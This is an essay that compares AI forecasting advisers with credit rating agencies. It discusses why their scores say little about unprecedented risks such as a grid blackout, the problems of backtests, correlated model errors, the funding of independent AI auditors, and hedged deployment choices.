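Suppose three advisers have equally good records but put the chance of a blackout at 2%, 6% and 15%. The company can hire the one with the lowest estimate and truthfully tell the regulator that no adviser has a better record. This is ratings shopping, and it works even if all three advisers are honest. Their scores can't show which estimate is right, because none of their records covers this question.

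#### When would an error show?

Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a blackout within five years at 2%, and a sceptical engineer puts it at 20%. Five years without a blackout are 98% likely if the adviser is right and 80% likely if the engineer is, so that outcome would favour the adviser by only about 1.2 to 1. It would take 15 independent deployments, each going five years without a blackout, to favour the adviser by 20 to 1.

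An AI adviser would be out of date by the time it had a long record. Developers replace their models often, and a model that stays the same loses accuracy as its training data age. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study that measured a 21.5% decline on true-or-false questions over four years. A current AI system therefore has only a short record. Rating agencies had a similar problem with new securities, but a corporate rating meant roughly the same thing from one decade to the next.

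Some of the adviser's record still applies. The company could ask how often the grid's hardware fails, or whether a supplier will deliver on time, and trust the answers about as much as the scores suggest. Combining the answers is harder. If one fault could disable several safeguards at once, an adviser could assess each one correctly and still badly underestimate the overall danger, as the agencies did with tranches.

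### Tests that suit an AI better than an agency

The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. An AI system can answer the same question thousands of times, with different information each time, whereas nobody could send Moody's analysts back to 1925 to see how they would have rated bonds before the Great Depression.

One option is a *backtest*, in which researchers give a system only the information available at some past date and ask it what came next. This could supply many more crises than a live record, but the answers tend to leak. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that she did not, because the answer is already known and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, gave the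 answer away through their timing.

Search engines also reveal later information when a search is limited to older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

The model may also be recalling the outcome from its training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) observes that a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 doesn't need to infer from a 2021 central-bank statement that inflation is about to rise. Instructing the model to ignore later information is not enough to fix this. Metaculus cites research that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to answer as if they did not know an outcome.

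*Reading or Remembering?* instead compares versions of a model whose training ended at different dates. If a version does better on events that its training data could have covered, it is probably remembering them. This check is promising, but memory is likely to be the biggest problem for the events that would make the best tests. Any current model's training data covers the collapse of ABS CDOs, so its rating of a 2006 ABS CDO would not show that it could have predicted the collapse. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the collapse.

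Researchers can also withhold a whole subject from tuning. For example, they can tune an adviser on politics and sport, then score it on finance to see how much its accuracy drops. If events that it gives a 2% chance happen 6% of the time in finance, users would have reason to be suspicious of its low probabilities on other new subjects. The test is still easier than a real change of regime, because the underlying model was trained on plenty of text about finance.

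Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. In 2006 an investor could have asked an agency what share of AAA tranches would fail if house prices fell by 10% nationwide. Fitch gave a revealing answer to a similar question on a conference call in March 2007. An AI adviser can answer hundreds of these questions about the grid, such as how likely a blackout is if two power lines fail during a heatwave.

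It is less clear that the answers would be good. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement. The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes. Nobody knows how well the results will carry over to the real world.

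Finally, users can check whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent. If it puts the chance of a blackout at 3% within two years and 2% within five, at least one answer is wrong. Users can see this before any outcome is known, so the check works even on unprecedented questions. Passing it is not strong evidence of accuracy, though. The agencies' Gaussian copula models produced consistent probabilities and still failed on ABS CDOs.

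### Many copies, one mistake

AI advisers may share errors even more than the rating agencies did, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. An electricity company that consults three AI products built on the same model may believe it has three independent opinions, when the second and third add little to the first.

Systems from different developers can also rely on the same source. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on American interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. According to the system's reasoning for one decision, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". On ForecastBench, Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts that correlated above 0.95 with market prices, although he notes that this doesn't prove copying.

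Some developers of forecasting systems combine models from different companies so that their errors partly cancel out. This helps only when the errors differ. If every model has learned from the same optimistic articles about a new technology, averaging their forecasts leaves the optimism in place. If electricity companies all rely on similar advisers, they could all make the same mistake in the same year.

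### Who pays the people who check AI?

Public tournaments don't score most claims about whether an AI system is safe, so users have to rely on outside evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, these evaluators get their money mainly from philanthropy and the AI companies. The paper warns of a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they assess. It suggests that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund the work instead, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well these alternatives would work.

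The ratings case supports the warning, but it also suggests being careful about who replaces the developer. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants an accurate assessment, while an insurer that simply wants to hold less capital may prefer a lenient assessment, as with private credit ratings.

Changing who pays would not be enough if developers still chose their evaluators. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to auditors the developer did not select. At present, developers decide who can test their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Developers may therefore have more power over evaluators than banks had over rating agencies, since a bank could take its next deal elsewhere but a developer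 can stop an evaluator's work altogether.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting evaluations. The checklist covers how the evaluators were chosen, whether the developer had paid them before, and whether they disclosed any conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting money and distributing it as separate problems. This distinction is useful because the difficulty with Senator Franken's plan for credit ratings was deciding how a board should distribute the work.

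Current arrangements for outside checks are mostly voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The newsletter writer thezvi adds in *AI #188* that the accord called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. By early December OpenAI had agreed to allow some form of them, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. They could see far more than an outsider with ordinary access, but if a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the evaluators have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

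### Is unscored advice any better?

One reply to these doubts is that the alternatives are worse. The electricity company has to decide somehow, and an expert with no published record may be overconfident, biased or wrong. *AIA Forecaster* notes that even specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field. If an unscored adviser and a well-scored one disagree and nothing else separates them, it makes sense to give the well-scored one more weight.

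In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters' proven records gave them no advantage over the experts, but 38 questions are too few to settle whether such records help in forecasting these risks.

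A good score does the most harm when it replaces other precautions, as ratings did when CDOs outbid the buyers who had checked the loans. The electricity company could make a similar mistake if it dismissed its engineers or removed the manual controls because of the adviser's 2%.

It could instead choose a plan that would still be acceptable if the adviser were badly wrong. Suppose that running the whole grid with the new system would earn $100 million, and that a major blackout would cost $2 billion. A trial in one district, with manual controls still in place, would earn $20 million, and a failure there would cost $50 million. These are the expected gains after subtracting the expected cost of failure:

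| Plan | If the chance of failure is 2% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | $60 million | −$300 million |
| One district | $19 million | $10 million |

A company that fully trusted the adviser would choose the whole grid. Choosing the district trial instead would cost it $41 million in expected gains if the adviser was right, but would avoid an expected loss of $300 million if the true chance of failure was ten times higher.
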